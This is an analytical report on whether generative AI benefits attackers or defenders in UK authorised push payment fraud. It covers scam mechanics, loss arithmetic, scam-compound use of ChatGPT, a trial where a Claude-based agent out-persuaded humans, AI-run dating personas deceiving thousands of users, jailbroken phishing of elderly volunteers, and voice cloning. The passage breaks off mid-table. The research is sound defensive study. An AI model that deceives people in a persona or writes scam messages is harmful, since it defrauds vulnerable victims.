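# Authorised push payment fraud as evidence on whether generative AI helps attackers or defenders more

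## How an authorised push payment scam works and how to tell who is gaining

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal deceives someone into sending money from their own bank account. It is called a "push" payment because the payer tells their bank to send the money, whereas with a card or direct debit the payee's side draws it in. Victims may think they are buying a car, investing savings, helping a partner they met online or moving money away from a thief. In unauthorised fraud, by contrast, someone other than the account holder makes the payment without permission, for example with stolen card details.

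Generative AI, software that produces text, speech, images or video on request, is useful to both attackers and defenders. Criminals can use it to write messages, hold conversations and copy voices. Banks, online platforms and phone networks use several kinds of AI to detect scams and the accounts behind them. APP fraud may therefore help show whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more, and British banks publish the losses for each type of scam. UK Finance, the trade association for British banks and payment firms, put total APP losses at £316m across 138,345 cases in the first half of 2026, up 22% by value on a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Whether this rise means attackers are winning depends on what caused it.

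### One scam in four stages

Alan, an invented victim, is 61 and has some savings. On a social network he sees an advert for a trading fund, with a photograph of a television presenter he likes, and he leaves his phone number. This is the contact stage, and the company that sold the advert is best placed to stop it. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) describes a trial in which the trade body shared intelligence with a large platform, and detection of fraudulent adverts rose by 30%. When a scam starts with a call or a text, the phone network has the same chance to stop it. Business Quarter reported that 58% of APP cases in the first half of 2026 started on online platforms and 16% on phone networks, though each channel accounted for a third of the money lost.

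Other statistics show a larger share of fraud starting by phone. The Office for National Statistics interviews a sample of households in England and Wales about crimes they have suffered, including fraud of every kind. In its results for the year to March 2025, victim and fraudster had no contact in 79% of fraud incidents. Where they did, contact began with a phone call in 39% of incidents, online in 32%, by email in 13% and by text in 4%. Part of the difference is probably that purchase scams make up most APP cases, and people who answer a fake listing start the exchange themselves.

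The next stage is persuasion. For five weeks a woman who calls herself Alan's account manager messages him most days. She has him start with £250. A website shows the money growing, and when he asks for £50 back, he receives it. She warns him that banks try to keep customers from investing elsewhere and tells him what to answer if his bank asks questions. Few outsiders can see any of this. The messaging service might recognise the account from other users' complaints, and his family might notice a change in him. The police can warn payment firms about people who are especially vulnerable to fraud, but they sent only 741 such notices in 2025. Alan's bank has seen one payment of £250, which resembles thousands of genuine ones. UK Finance notes that investment scams often begin with small sums, and romance scams average 9.7 payments per case.

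Then the account manager mentions a fund that closes on Friday. Alan opens his banking app with his fingerprint, types in the company's name and account details and sends £4,000, then £5,000 two days later. At the payment stage, his bank is the last party able to stop the money before it leaves his account. It can compare the transfer with his past behaviour, show a warning, hold the payment, telephone him or refuse. Mobile networks can help by sending the bank real-time signals under an arrangement called Scams Signal. If Alan had gone to a branch, the staff could have called the police under a scheme called the Banking Protocol. The scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and, by UK Finance's count, saved customers £58.8m.

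In the last stage the criminals remove the money. Alan's transfers have gone to a mule account, a bank account that criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it on. This one is in the name of a company that does no business. The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) lists fake companies among the criminals' tools and blames historic weaknesses in British company registration. Within half an hour the money has moved through three more accounts to an exchange abroad, where someone turns it into cryptocurrency. The receiving bank could have noticed that a new account was filling and emptying at once, and frozen it. The victim's bank can also alert other banks quickly through a shared platform. UK Finance counted 12,438 money mules disrupted in 2025. The receiving bank also has a financial reason to act, because sending and receiving firms have shared the liability for refunding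 victims since October 2024 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

In the British statistics, Alan would appear as one case (one account that lost money), three payments and a loss of £9,250. That loss is gross, so if the receiving bank froze half of the money and returned it to him, the published loss would still be £9,250. Good work in the last stage therefore hardly changes the headline figure. If his own bank had blocked the first transfer and he had given up, there would be no case to count.

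### Eight types of scam, and why a fingerprint does not help

British banks sort APP fraud into eight types, in two groups. In malicious redirection, the victim means to pay a genuine payee, but a criminal diverts the money. In malicious payee fraud, the money reaches the person or company the victim chose, but that payee is fraudulent.

| Family | Type | What the victim believes |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious redirection | Invoice and mandate | A solicitor, builder or supplier has changed bank details |
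| Malicious redirection | CEO | The head of the victim's own organisation needs an urgent payment |
| Malicious redirection | Impersonation of police or bank staff | Savings are under attack and must go to a "safe account" |
| Malicious redirection | Other impersonation | A utility, phone company or government department is owed money |
| Malicious payee | Purchase | The seller will deliver the goods |
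| Malicious payee | Investment | The fund or asset will pay a high return |
| Malicious payee | Romance | A partner, usually met online, needs help |
| Malicious payee | Advance fee | A fee will release a larger sum, or a deposit will secure a car or a holiday |

The split matters because Confirmation of Payee, one of the main defences, works mostly on one side of it. The check tells the payer whether the name they typed matches the name on the receiving account. Suppose a house buyer types her solicitor's name, but the account number she has been given belongs to a stranger. The check shows a mismatch, which gives her a reason to stop, although a criminal who has her on the telephone may be able to explain it away. Alan typed the name of a fraudulent company and the account was in that company's name, so his check showed a match. Warnings have a similar weakness, since UK Finance judges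 that a customer who believes the payee is genuine is likely to go ahead anyway.

Passwords, fingerprints and one-time codes don't stop APP fraud because they only confirm that the account holder is giving the instruction, which is true in these scams. *Philipp v Barclays*, which reached the British Supreme Court in 2023, is an extreme example. According to Wedlake Bell's *Quincecare Duty Redefined* (2023), a law firm's note on the case, a fraudster persuaded Mr and Mrs Philipp to transfer £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. A police officer visited them at home and told them it was a fraud, but Mrs Philipp still went to a Barclays branch and authorised the transfer in person.

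She lost on the main legal point too. She relied on the Quincecare duty, which requires a bank to withhold a payment when it has good grounds to suspect that someone acting for its customer is stealing from that customer. The court decided unanimously that the duty does not apply when customers give the instruction themselves. DLA Piper's *Quincecare Duty Recast by the Supreme Court* (2023) quotes Lord Leggatt's view that a bank's basic duty to make the payments its customer orders "is strict". Payment firms must now refund most victims of domestic APP fraud under the reimbursement requirement, but it would not have covered a transfer abroad like hers.

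A fraud is an APP fraud if the criminal deceives the victim into making the payment. If he instead talks the victim into reading out a one-time passcode and uses it to make the payment himself, the fraud is unauthorised. The Home Office describes how criminals took up the passcode trick after banks made two-factor authentication standard, and UK Finance reports that it is now a common way to compromise cards. Better authentication may therefore push some criminals from unauthorised fraud to APP fraud, where they persuade victims to pay instead of stealing their credentials. Banks refund almost all unauthorised card fraud, while victims of APP fraud got back 65% of the money in the first half of 2026.

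### The arithmetic of a loss

The offence-defence balance is how much attackers gain compared with defenders when a technology improves or when both sides invest more. In payment fraud, the balance favours offence if criminals take more money after both they and the banks adopt the new tools, and defence if they take less.

To see where either side might gain, it helps to split the money lost into four factors:

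loss = approaches × share persuaded to pay × (1 − share of payments stopped) × average loss

An approach, or attempt, is any contact a scammer makes with a target. Platforms and phone networks mainly try to reduce the number of approaches. Public warnings and suspicious relatives can reduce the share of approaches that persuade the target, and banks try to increase the share of payments that are stopped. The following numbers are invented.

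| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2, losses held level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches | 1.0m | 1.6m | 1.6m |
| Share persuaded to pay | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Payments attempted | 10,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Share of payments stopped | 50% | 65% | 68.75% |
| Payments that get through | 5,000 | 5,600 | 5,000 |
| Average loss | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Total loss | £10m | £11.2m | £10m |

The banks in this example now stop 65% of scam payments, up from 50%, but losses still rise by 12%. Approaches grew by 60%, while the share of payments getting through fell by only 30%, from 50% to 35% (1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12). To hold losses at £10m, the banks would have had to stop 68.75%. In general, if approaches multiply by some number, the share getting through must be divided by the same number to keep losses level. Starting from 50% stopped, banks must stop 75% if approaches double and 95% if they grow tenfold.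 If approaches don't change, raising the share stopped by 15 percentage points cuts losses by 30% when banks start at 50% and by 75% when they start at 80%.

The formula is true by definition, so the difficulty is in measuring its factors consistently. The prevention rate that banks publish for unauthorised fraud is a share of value, which can differ widely from the share of payments. If a bank faces ten scam payments, eight of £500 and two of £8,000, and catches only the two large ones, it stops 20% of the payments and 80% of the money. Either rate gives the correct loss of £4,000, but the 20% must be used with the average payment that got through (£500) and the 80% with the average payment attempted (£2,000).

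Scams with many payments make it even harder to tell who is gaining. If a bank steps in at the fifth of ten transfers, the scam has still happened, but the bank's success would appear as a lower average loss per case.

The average also depends on the mix of scams. In 2025 purchase scams cost £671 per case and CEO scams just over £28,000, so if criminals switched from impersonating CEOs to selling fake concert tickets, the average would fall without any change in the skill of attackers or defenders. Applying the formula to each type of scam separately is safer.

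Changes in the number of approaches and the share of people persuaded can also offset each other. If cheap automated messages let criminals contact 3.2m people, but the extra targets are less likely to be persuaded and only 0.5% of all those contacted try to pay, there are still 16,000 attempted payments, as in the example. A large increase in scam messages is therefore weak evidence that losses have risen. The share of payments stopped also will not stay fixed once banks have raised it. According to the Home Office's strategy, defensive measures "rarely stop criminals for long".

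### Three meanings of keeping up

People who ask whether defenders are keeping up may be asking about the total lost. By that standard, the banks in the example are failing. Measuring this requires a series of losses with stable definitions, preferably compared with the volume of payments, because more transfers mean more chances for fraud even if no single transfer becomes riskier. UK Finance gives card fraud as a ratio of card spending, but its annual report has no such ratio for APP fraud. This omission can matter. For example, Open Banking (2026), which monitors payments that customers start through third-party services linked to their bank accounts, reported that fraud on those payments was growing broadly in line with their volume, according to the banks involved.

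They may instead mean the share of fraud that the defence stops, in which case the same banks are doing better than before. Measuring this requires a count of attempts as well as losses. UK Finance has that count for unauthorised fraud, and the banks stopped 70p in every £1 attempted in 2025. It publishes no such rate for APP fraud, probably because attempts are harder to count. When a bank blocks a payment with a stolen card, the cardholder can confirm that they didn't make it. When it blocks a transfer like Alan's, the customer insists that the payment is genuine, and is sometimes right. An unknown number of people also give up after a warning without telling anyone why.

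The data on APP fraud are incomplete. The £58.8m saved through the Banking Protocol covers only that scheme. BioCatch, which supplies behavioural fraud detection to banks, wrote in a foreword to the annual report that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose by 62% in 2025. The foreword does not define an attempt, so the 62% cannot be used directly in the formula.

Neither measure isolates the effect of AI, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. We can't observe what would have happened, so the same published figures are consistent with AI having reduced losses or increased them. Assuming the year-2 loss of £11.2m is real, suppose that without generative AI, approaches would still have reached 1.5m and banks with older tools would have stopped 60% of them. Losses would then have been £12m, so AI saved £0.8m even though losses rose that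 year. If approaches would instead have reached only 1.1m and banks would have stopped 55%, losses would have been £9.9m, so AI added £1.3m.

To choose between them, researchers need a comparison. They can compare scams in which criminals used AI with scams in which they did not, or banks that adopted a detection tool early with banks that adopted it late. They can also compare types of scam for which AI should be very useful with types for which it should not. Experiments can test single factors, such as whether a model's messages persuade more people than a human's.

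### What reported cases leave out

All of these comparisons rely on reported cases. The *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), from Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, covers 506 people who said in August 2025 that they had fallen for an APP scam since the previous November. Of these, 56% had told their bank, 11% had told the police and 26% had told no one. Sixty per cent had lost less than £200, which partly explains why some kept quiet. Among the 109 who had lost money and never tried to get it back, 46% had not realised that they could, 36% thought the sum was too small to bother with and 32% thought the loss was their own fault. The percentages are approximate because respondents were members of an online panel describing their own experience, and some may have confused APP fraud with card fraud.

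A gap of this size would barely affect trends if it stayed constant. But if the proportion of victims who tell their bank rose from 56% to 70%, reported cases would rise by a quarter with no change in the crime. A promise of refunds might well encourage more victims to report. There is little sign of this so far. In the regulator's 2024 survey, 53% had told their bank, although that survey asked about a longer period.

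Police figures are less reliable. For the year to June 2026, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated 4.5 million fraud incidents from its household survey, against 348,944 reported directly to Report Fraud, the national reporting service, or about one in thirteen. The ONS considers recorded fraud unreliable for both levels and trends. Its bulletin attributes a 79% one-year rise in reports passed to the service by UK Finance mainly to increased engagement with UK Finance's member firms. The household survey avoids this problem, but it leaves out businesses, which bear most of the losses from CEO scams and from invoice and mandate scams, and its categories do not separate APP fraud from other fraud.

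The bank data also lag behind the scams themselves. UK Finance records a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, and victims of investment or romance scams can take years to realise what has happened. Losses in both types reached their highest recorded level in 2025, but those figures probably include scams that began before capable chatbots were in wide use, and some scams run with chatbots in 2025 have yet to be discovered. Any effect of AI on recorded losses would therefore be spread over several years, and the spread would be longest in the types of scam where automated conversation would be most useful.

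The most important gap in this evidence is that nobody has to record whether a criminal used AI. Most victims have no way of knowing, because they cannot tell whether a model wrote a fluent message. Victims can be unsure even of where the scam began, and the share of APP losses for which banks could not establish this rose from 4% in 2022 to 24% in 2025.

The annual report has no table of AI use, but its press release (UK Finance, 2026) includes a statement that criminals are using AI to "industrialise operations". The Home Office also writes that criminals are adopting deepfakes, language models and voice cloning. Both statements may well be right, but neither includes a figure. Even a steep rise in AI use could have only a small effect on losses if AI mostly replaces work that criminals already did by hand.

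### Patterns to look for, fixed in advance

The data are imprecise enough that almost any result could be made to fit a favoured story afterwards, so it helps to state beforehand what each answer would look like.

If attackers gain more than defenders, losses should rise fastest in the types of scam where AI supplies something that used to be scarce. Romance and investment scams need weeks of attentive conversation, and impersonation and CEO scams need a convincing voice or manner, but a purchase scam needs little more than a listing. The rise should start after late 2022, when capable chatbots became freely available, with some delay because cases take time to confirm. It should exceed the growth in payments and remain after correcting for changes in reporting. Where investigators can tell which criminals used AI, those criminals should be persuading more people, or taking more from each,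 than criminals who did not.

If defenders were gaining, the share of approaches stopped would rise first. It would have to rise enough to outweigh the growth in approaches, as with the 68.75% in the example, and total losses would then fall. Banks that adopted better detection early should do better than banks that waited. The fall in losses should also hold when neighbouring types of scam are counted, because a bank that drives criminals from impersonation into investment scams has moved some of the loss rather than prevented it.

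AI would seem to matter little if scam types with high and low exposure to it moved together, if the trends from before 2022 continued, or if the turning points coincided with new rules and payment habits rather than new tools. The Open Banking finding that fraud grew about as fast as payments is evidence of this kind, though it rests on what banks told the monitor informally. Losses could also stay flat because large gains on both sides cancelled out. Total losses would not distinguish that from AI having no effect, but the number of approaches and the share stopped would, because both would have jumped if each side had gained.

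Some patterns will have more than one possible explanation. If redirection losses fell while malicious payee losses rose, AI might be making long persuasion easier. Name checks might equally be pushing criminals towards scams in which the name is correct, with AI playing no part. If the two trends diverged before 2022, that would favour the name checks, while a sharp widening of the gap afterwards would be consistent with AI playing a part.

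## Generated text and automated conversation in investment and romance scams

A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, could have written every message that Alan's account manager sent him over five weeks. How much that would add to a criminal's income depends on what other work the scam requires and who does it.

### The work behind five weeks of messages

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of scam compounds in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Scam compounds are guarded sites where the workers of criminal companies live and work. The UN estimates that the industry has hundreds of thousands of workers, some trafficked and some willing, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Of those interviewed, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking, and the rest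 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. They described romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds a romance or friendship online and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment, so the crime falls under two of the British categories, investment and romance scams.

| Task | Who does it | What a language model can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets and opening chats | Low-level workers, in bulk | Varied first messages, profile text, adverts |
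| Screening | Low-level workers, then the team | Summaries of each target's wealth and interest |
| Building trust | Low-level workers, over weeks or months | Replies in a steady persona |
| Translating | Low-level workers | Nearly all of it |
| Introducing the investment and closing | Senior staff | Drafts and forged documents, with a person in charge |

In the first few conversations, workers find out the target's job, family, hobbies and investment experience. The team drops people who have little money, reply rarely or keep doubting. With the rest, workers follow a script and play a persona. One survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, a trade the gang chose because most men would not ask about the details. Once the target trusts the worker, a senior colleague takes over and runs the fake investment much as in Alan's case. When the victim tries to withdraw the money,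 the colleague invents fees.

Gressel and colleagues mapped the roles of about 300 people in one scam division in Myanmar. Of these, 87% worked on first contact and trust-building, and the remaining 13%, about 40 people, handled closing, management, money laundering and technical work. One division is only a rough guide to the industry, but the split suggests that a language model could replace the most labour in first contact and trust-building. Other inputs are already cheap. One survivor had heard that a copy of a fake investment website cost a little over $200.

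### What the compounds already use

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to polish drafts, translate, and get suggested replies to a victim's latest messages. More automated methods, such as one worker answering several victims at once with a model's help, came up in fewer than 35% of interviews. Nobody described a model running the whole trust-building stage alone. The researchers recruited interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the 34 are not a random sample of scammers. But a Kenyan survivor of KK Park, a compound in Myanmar, gave The Japan Times a similar account, describing a room of hundreds of forced workers, many of whom used the free version of ChatGPT to write to Americans.

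Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil's records show how many people one scam worker can reach. Traffickers took him to a compound in Myanmar, where he posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman named Ella and had four days to make each target fall in love. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (ABC News, 2026), which carries an Associated Press and "Frontline" investigation, reports that he typically chatted with more than 100 people at once. Files he smuggled out cover about 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in a single month. Few of these conversations can have been long, but he probably could not have approached farmers in Kyrgyzstan and Georgia and a port officer in Argentina without translation software.

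Some companies sell scammers software that translates and generates messages. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a report for C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examines two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. KT Smart Translation works in over 100 languages inside 14 social media platforms and includes a role-play chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. SCRM Champion gathers 15 platforms on one screen, generates automatic replies and lets one scammer pass a victim to another. A companion product reports workers' behaviour to their bosses. The report relies largely on source code, company websites and marketing, which are better evidence of what the tools can do than of how much they help scammers. Blockchain analysis for the Associated Press found that buyers of the tools took in tens of millions of dollars, but it cannot show how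 much they would have taken without them.

A UN Office on Drugs and Crime report put 2025 scam losses across East Asia, Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand at $88.3bn to $114.1bn, as McPherson reported for Reuters in July 2026. The report also documents criminals' use of generative AI and automated fraud, according to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*, but neither the Reuters nor the OCCRP account gives AI's share of the losses.

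### A model against a person for a week

Earlier studies had found that people often cannot tell a model from a person in text conversation. Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could pass as a person for days and whether people would then do what it asked. They recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks. Four took part only in a pilot and ten withdrew, leaving 22. Each participant chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each and believing both were people. One was a person from the university with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a software agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app standing in for a fake investment platform.

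Participants trusted the model more overall (p ≈ 0.007). The advantage was clearest in emotional trust and weaker in judgements of reliability. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model, and one called its persona "a very good listener".

In the trial, 46% of the 22 participants (about ten people) installed the app the model recommended, and 18% (about four) installed the one the person recommended. If the two partners were equally persuasive, a gap of six or more people would arise by chance between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many participants agreed to both requests. The apps also differed, since the person recommended a puzzle game and the model a productivity tool. The trial is therefore good evidence that a model can match a briefly trained person at building trust, but weaker evidence that it is two and a half times as persuasive.

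The trial's results are hard to apply to real scams. Its human partners lacked the months of practice that real scammers have, which makes the model look better by comparison. Its participants were probably more familiar with technology than typical victims, which may bias the result the other way. They had also agreed to chat every day, so the trial could not test the first few messages, when many real targets drop out. Installing a free app is also much easier than sending savings. Finally, the trial compared a model with a person, but workers in scam compounds already use models. Replacing those workers entirely would therefore probably add less than the gap between 46% and 18% suggests, even if that gap is accurate.

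The newest experiments don't fill these gaps, because they use models on both sides. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) simulates a scammer and a target over many turns. It leaves out OpenAI's GPT models, which consistently refused to produce scam content at the first turn. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tests whether models will run an advance-fee scam on a marketplace, with no human buyer. *Game of Phones* (2026) simulates bots that waste phone scammers' time, and warns that tactics that beat the bots would probably fail on real victims, who respond to psychological pressure. These experiments can help developers compare how models behave, but they provide little evidence of how many people would pay.

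One field test, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), did use real targets. Researchers recruited 108 older volunteers through a seniors' community and a computer club in California and sent each one to three AI-written phishing emails, which try to get the reader to click a harmful link. The volunteers had agreed only to a study of behaviour around email. Some clicked, including on an email written by Meta's AI, and then saw a page explaining the study. Every email was AI-written, so the test cannot show whether a human scammer would have done worse. Clicking a link is also a much smaller step than making deposits for weeks in an investment scam.

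Gressel and colleagues also tested whether automatic filters would detect romance-baiting conversations. They generated 250 week-long dialogues, had experts check a sample, and ran them through moderation tools from Meta, OpenAI and Google. None of the tools correctly identified any of the dialogues. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of them, but for unrelated reasons, such as mistaking a friendly joke for harassment. Meta's tool flagged 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which contain open threats, so the tools seem to miss romance-baiting because it is friendly. This may also explain why workers in scam compounds could use ChatGPT every day, since translating an affectionate message looks harmless, while the GPT models in the simulation refused at once when asked to play a scammer.

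### Scams that automated the conversation

AI companies can see part of what criminals do with their models and have published cases. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most used AI in scams they already knew how to run, and most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation. OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. That ratio doesn't show which side gains more, because a scammer can send one translated message to hundreds of people, while a worried customer usually asks about one message.

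In 2026, OpenAI banned a network based in Poipet, a Cambodian border city. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), its members used ChatGPT to write as invented lovers, investment experts and police officers, and to keep records of workers' debts and fines. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a more automated scam, which the company named "Date Bait". Paid social media adverts led young Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent them on to Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT continued the conversation alongside automated messages. People still handled the payment stage, in which a "mentor" pressed the men to pay for a series of tasks. OpenAI judged that the scam probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month, but most of its evidence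 was what the scammers themselves had typed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the largest published case, in which a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas running on Anthropic's Claude exchanged about 2.36m messages with at least 25,000 people. About three-quarters of the profiles that users saw were AI. The studio also paid real people to make video calls and follow users back on social media, which the personas could not do. Anthropic's investigators noted that no single exchange revealed the deception, which fits the poor results of the filters.

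Unlike romance-baiting, this scam made money by selling users in-app coins to keep chatting. It did not depend on a large bank transfer at the end and had less need for mule accounts. That probably explains why the studio could automate so much of it, and also means that most of its income would not appear in APP fraud figures. A smaller case from 2025 involved a Telegram bot that other scammers could use to generate messages. It worked in several languages and targeted people in the United States, Japan and Korea, according to Wccftech's *Anthropic Flags Alarming Rise In AI-Powered Cybercrime*.

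Each company sees only its own service and chooses which cases to publish. Criminals who run a downloadable model on their own machines would not appear in these reports.

### What a conversation costs

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scams were not fully automated mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying a model's developer for each message. A rough calculation makes this plausible.

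Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that is on average a little shorter than a word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the main model in the trial, had a list price in 2025 of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. If the software reads 3,000 tokens of notes and recent chat before each message, then writes 50, each message costs 0.9 cents for reading and under 0.1 cents for writing. The dating-app network exchanged about 94 messages per user in two weeks. If the model wrote all of them, which overstates its work, it would cost about 92 cents per user over the two weeks, or 6.5 cents a day.

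| | At the 2025 list price | At a third of that price |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 1.0 cent | 0.3 cents |
| Six weeks with one target (283 messages) | $2.76 | $0.92 |
| 100 targets at once for a month (about 20,200 messages) | $197 | $66 |

A worker like Koorimannil, with 100 chats open at this pace, would send about 670 messages a day, or nearly one a minute over a 12-hour shift. The model would be cheaper if the worker cost the gang more than about $200 a month in pay, food, housing and guards. That threshold is sensitive to the assumptions, and cutting the notes to 1,000 tokens would lower it to about $76.

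Actual wages are hard to establish. Recruiters promise relatively high salaries (Fortune, 2025), but compounds then deduct fines and charge inflated prices for basic amenities. One of Gressel's interviewees received a bill for "breathing seaside air". A trafficked worker might cost less than $200 a month, and a willing, salaried one probably costs more. As model prices fall, models should therefore replace willing workers first, unless police raids make it expensive to hold people captive.

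The saving on each target is small compared with what a victim can lose, but it would have a larger effect on which targets are profitable to pursue. If one in 100 people who receive six weeks of messages eventually pays, and all other costs are ignored, a gang spending $2.76 per conversation breaks even when each paying victim loses $276. At $0.92 per conversation, it breaks even at $92. Gangs screen targets because attention is expensive, so cheaper attention should lead them to pursue people they now drop, many of whom have less to lose.

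### Which stage limits the income

A scam needs people who reply, workers who win their trust, senior staff who close, and accounts that receive the money. The stage with the lowest capacity limits how much the operation earns. For example, a gang's workers might bring 100 victims a month to the point of paying, while its closers could handle 120 and its mule accounts could take money from 110 before banks shut them. If a model made the workers two and a half times as effective, 250 people would be ready to pay, but the gang could take money from only 110, so its income would rise by 10%, not 150%. It could then recruit closers and buy more accounts, so in the longer run the cost of expanding each stage would matter more than its current capacity.

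Scams seem to be limited more by the number of people who keep replying than by the number of messages scammers can send. One worker could approach 50,000 people in a month. OpenAI's investigators judged that how a scam reaches people plays a significant part in its success, regardless of its use of AI. In "Date Bait", targeted adverts seem to have been a main driver of engagement. A platform that removes those adverts cuts off a source of targets that a better chatbot cannot replace.

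The labour needed to build trust also limits gangs, which would otherwise have no reason to screen people so strictly. They still seem to want human workers. The Poipet network advertised for "chatters" in 2026 and promised flights, meals and visas. The Associated Press reported at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in late 2025. Some probably replaced sites that the authorities had closed, but gangs would be unlikely to build so many if models handled most of the conversation.

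Closing is harder to automate. All 145 insiders said that senior specialists handle it. These specialists have to improvise when a victim resists, and a mistake can waste weeks of work. A model that drafts their messages may let each of them handle more victims, but there is less evidence of automation at this stage than at any other.

The evidence on moving the money is mixed. The UN's regional crime office describes specialist services for laundering, trafficking and data that different gangs share, and UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, adds that syndicates increasingly sell services to other criminals. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that more than $75bn in stolen cryptocurrency passed through scam-linked accounts in four years. Laundering capacity therefore seems able to grow, at least in cryptocurrency. A transfer from a British bank has to pass that bank's checks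 and then reach a mule account that no one has frozen. Fluent text helps only with the checks, and only if the scammer can coach the victim through the bank's questions.

The supplier of SCRM Champion closed in December 2025. If its software had been the limiting factor for its customers, their income should have fallen. But a large Telegram marketplace that scammers used stopped almost all its public trading at about the same time, so a fall could equally have come from losing that market.

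On this evidence, automated conversation probably adds to losses, but by much less than the laboratory result suggests, because the stages before and after the conversation would soon limit losses. The first sign in bank data should be more cases with a lower average loss, as gangs pursue people they used to drop. Translation should matter less in Britain than in countries whose languages few scammers speak, since gangs could already recruit English speakers. It might even draw some gangs towards those countries, which would hold British losses down without any improvement in British defences.

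## Cloned voices and faces in impersonation scams

Scammers can claim to be anyone in writing, but those who phone have usually impersonated people the victim has never met, because victims often notice when a familiar person's voice is wrong. Voice cloning, which produces speech that sounds like a particular person, lets callers also impersonate people the victim knows, such as a daughter or a finance director.

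### How software copies a voice

Voice cloning starts with a recording of the target. A model turns it into a speaker representation, a list of numbers that describes how a person sounds regardless of the words spoken. Recordings of the same speaker should give more similar lists than recordings of different speakers. A second model takes the list and a written sentence and generates audio of that sentence in the target's voice. The recording can be short because the models have already learned how speech generally works from many other people. Entrepreneur reports that McAfee, a security software company, claims three seconds of audio are enough for an 85% match. This does not mean the clone would fool 85% of listeners.

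Voice conversion does the same for live speech. It keeps the words, rhythm and emotion of the person talking but rebuilds the sound from the representation of the target's voice. Some systems now do this with a delay of under a tenth of a second, according to *Expose Your Disguise* (2026), which studies how to recover the original speaker. The paper describes speech generated from text as unsuitable for live fraud because its intonation is less natural. This is probably less true now that voice assistants hold spoken conversations with generated speech. Face-swapping software works similarly on video, putting one person's face on another's movements.

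### What a copied voice adds to three scams

A clone should be most useful when the victim knows the voice well. In the relative-in-trouble scam, the victim is told that a grandchild has had an accident or been arrested and needs money at once. According to the investigative news outlet VSquare, criminals used to pose as a police officer or a friend of the grandchild, but now they pose as the grandchild. Scammers can also make a trusted number appear on the victim's screen. Calling back is a good defence only if the victim uses a number they already had. Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) describes scammers who take over a person's social media account and then answer in that person's cloned voice when the family calls back through the account.

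Calls impersonating a bank or the police are different because the victim has never heard the supposed fraud investigator, so there is no familiar voice to copy. A generic synthetic voice could still replace the scammer's labour, and voice conversion could give a foreign caller a local accent. These uses would make calls cheaper and more fluent, much as automated text does for written messages.

The executive who orders a transfer falls somewhere between the two. An accounts clerk may have heard the chief executive at a few meetings, which is enough to recognise the voice but perhaps not to notice a flaw in a copy. Recordings of senior managers are often public, and their orders carry authority. VSquare cites a British energy company that sent €220,000 in 2019 after a call from the supposed head of its German parent. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes what seems to be the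 same case as an example of voice cloning but places the company in the United Arab Emirates, which suggests that people retell these early cases loosely.

### What listeners can hear

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial service and ran two experiments. In the first, 304 listeners judged whether pairs of clips came from the same person. When one clip was real and the other was its clone, the typical listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for clips of two real people with similar voices. The clones therefore kept most of what makes a voice recognisable. In the second experiment, 300 other listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated, and were right about 61% of the clones and 67% of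 the real voices.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared 40 human voices with their clones, using 50 British listeners in each experiment. Each voice spoke one sentence, and the researchers removed breaths, clicks and background noise from the recordings. Listeners called 58% of the clones human, against 62% of the real voices. They were much better at telling real voices from generic AI voices, which imitate no particular person. They called 41% of the generic voices human, against 81% of the real ones.

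*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) repeated a 2021 online listening game with speech from 138 systems, including newer ones, instead of 13. The table puts the results on a common scale. If a listener were only guessing, their two percentages would add up to about 100, however often they answered "fake".

| Experiment | Listeners | Fakes identified | Real voices identified | Sum |
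|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 61% | 67% | 128 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 50 | 42% | 62% | 104 |
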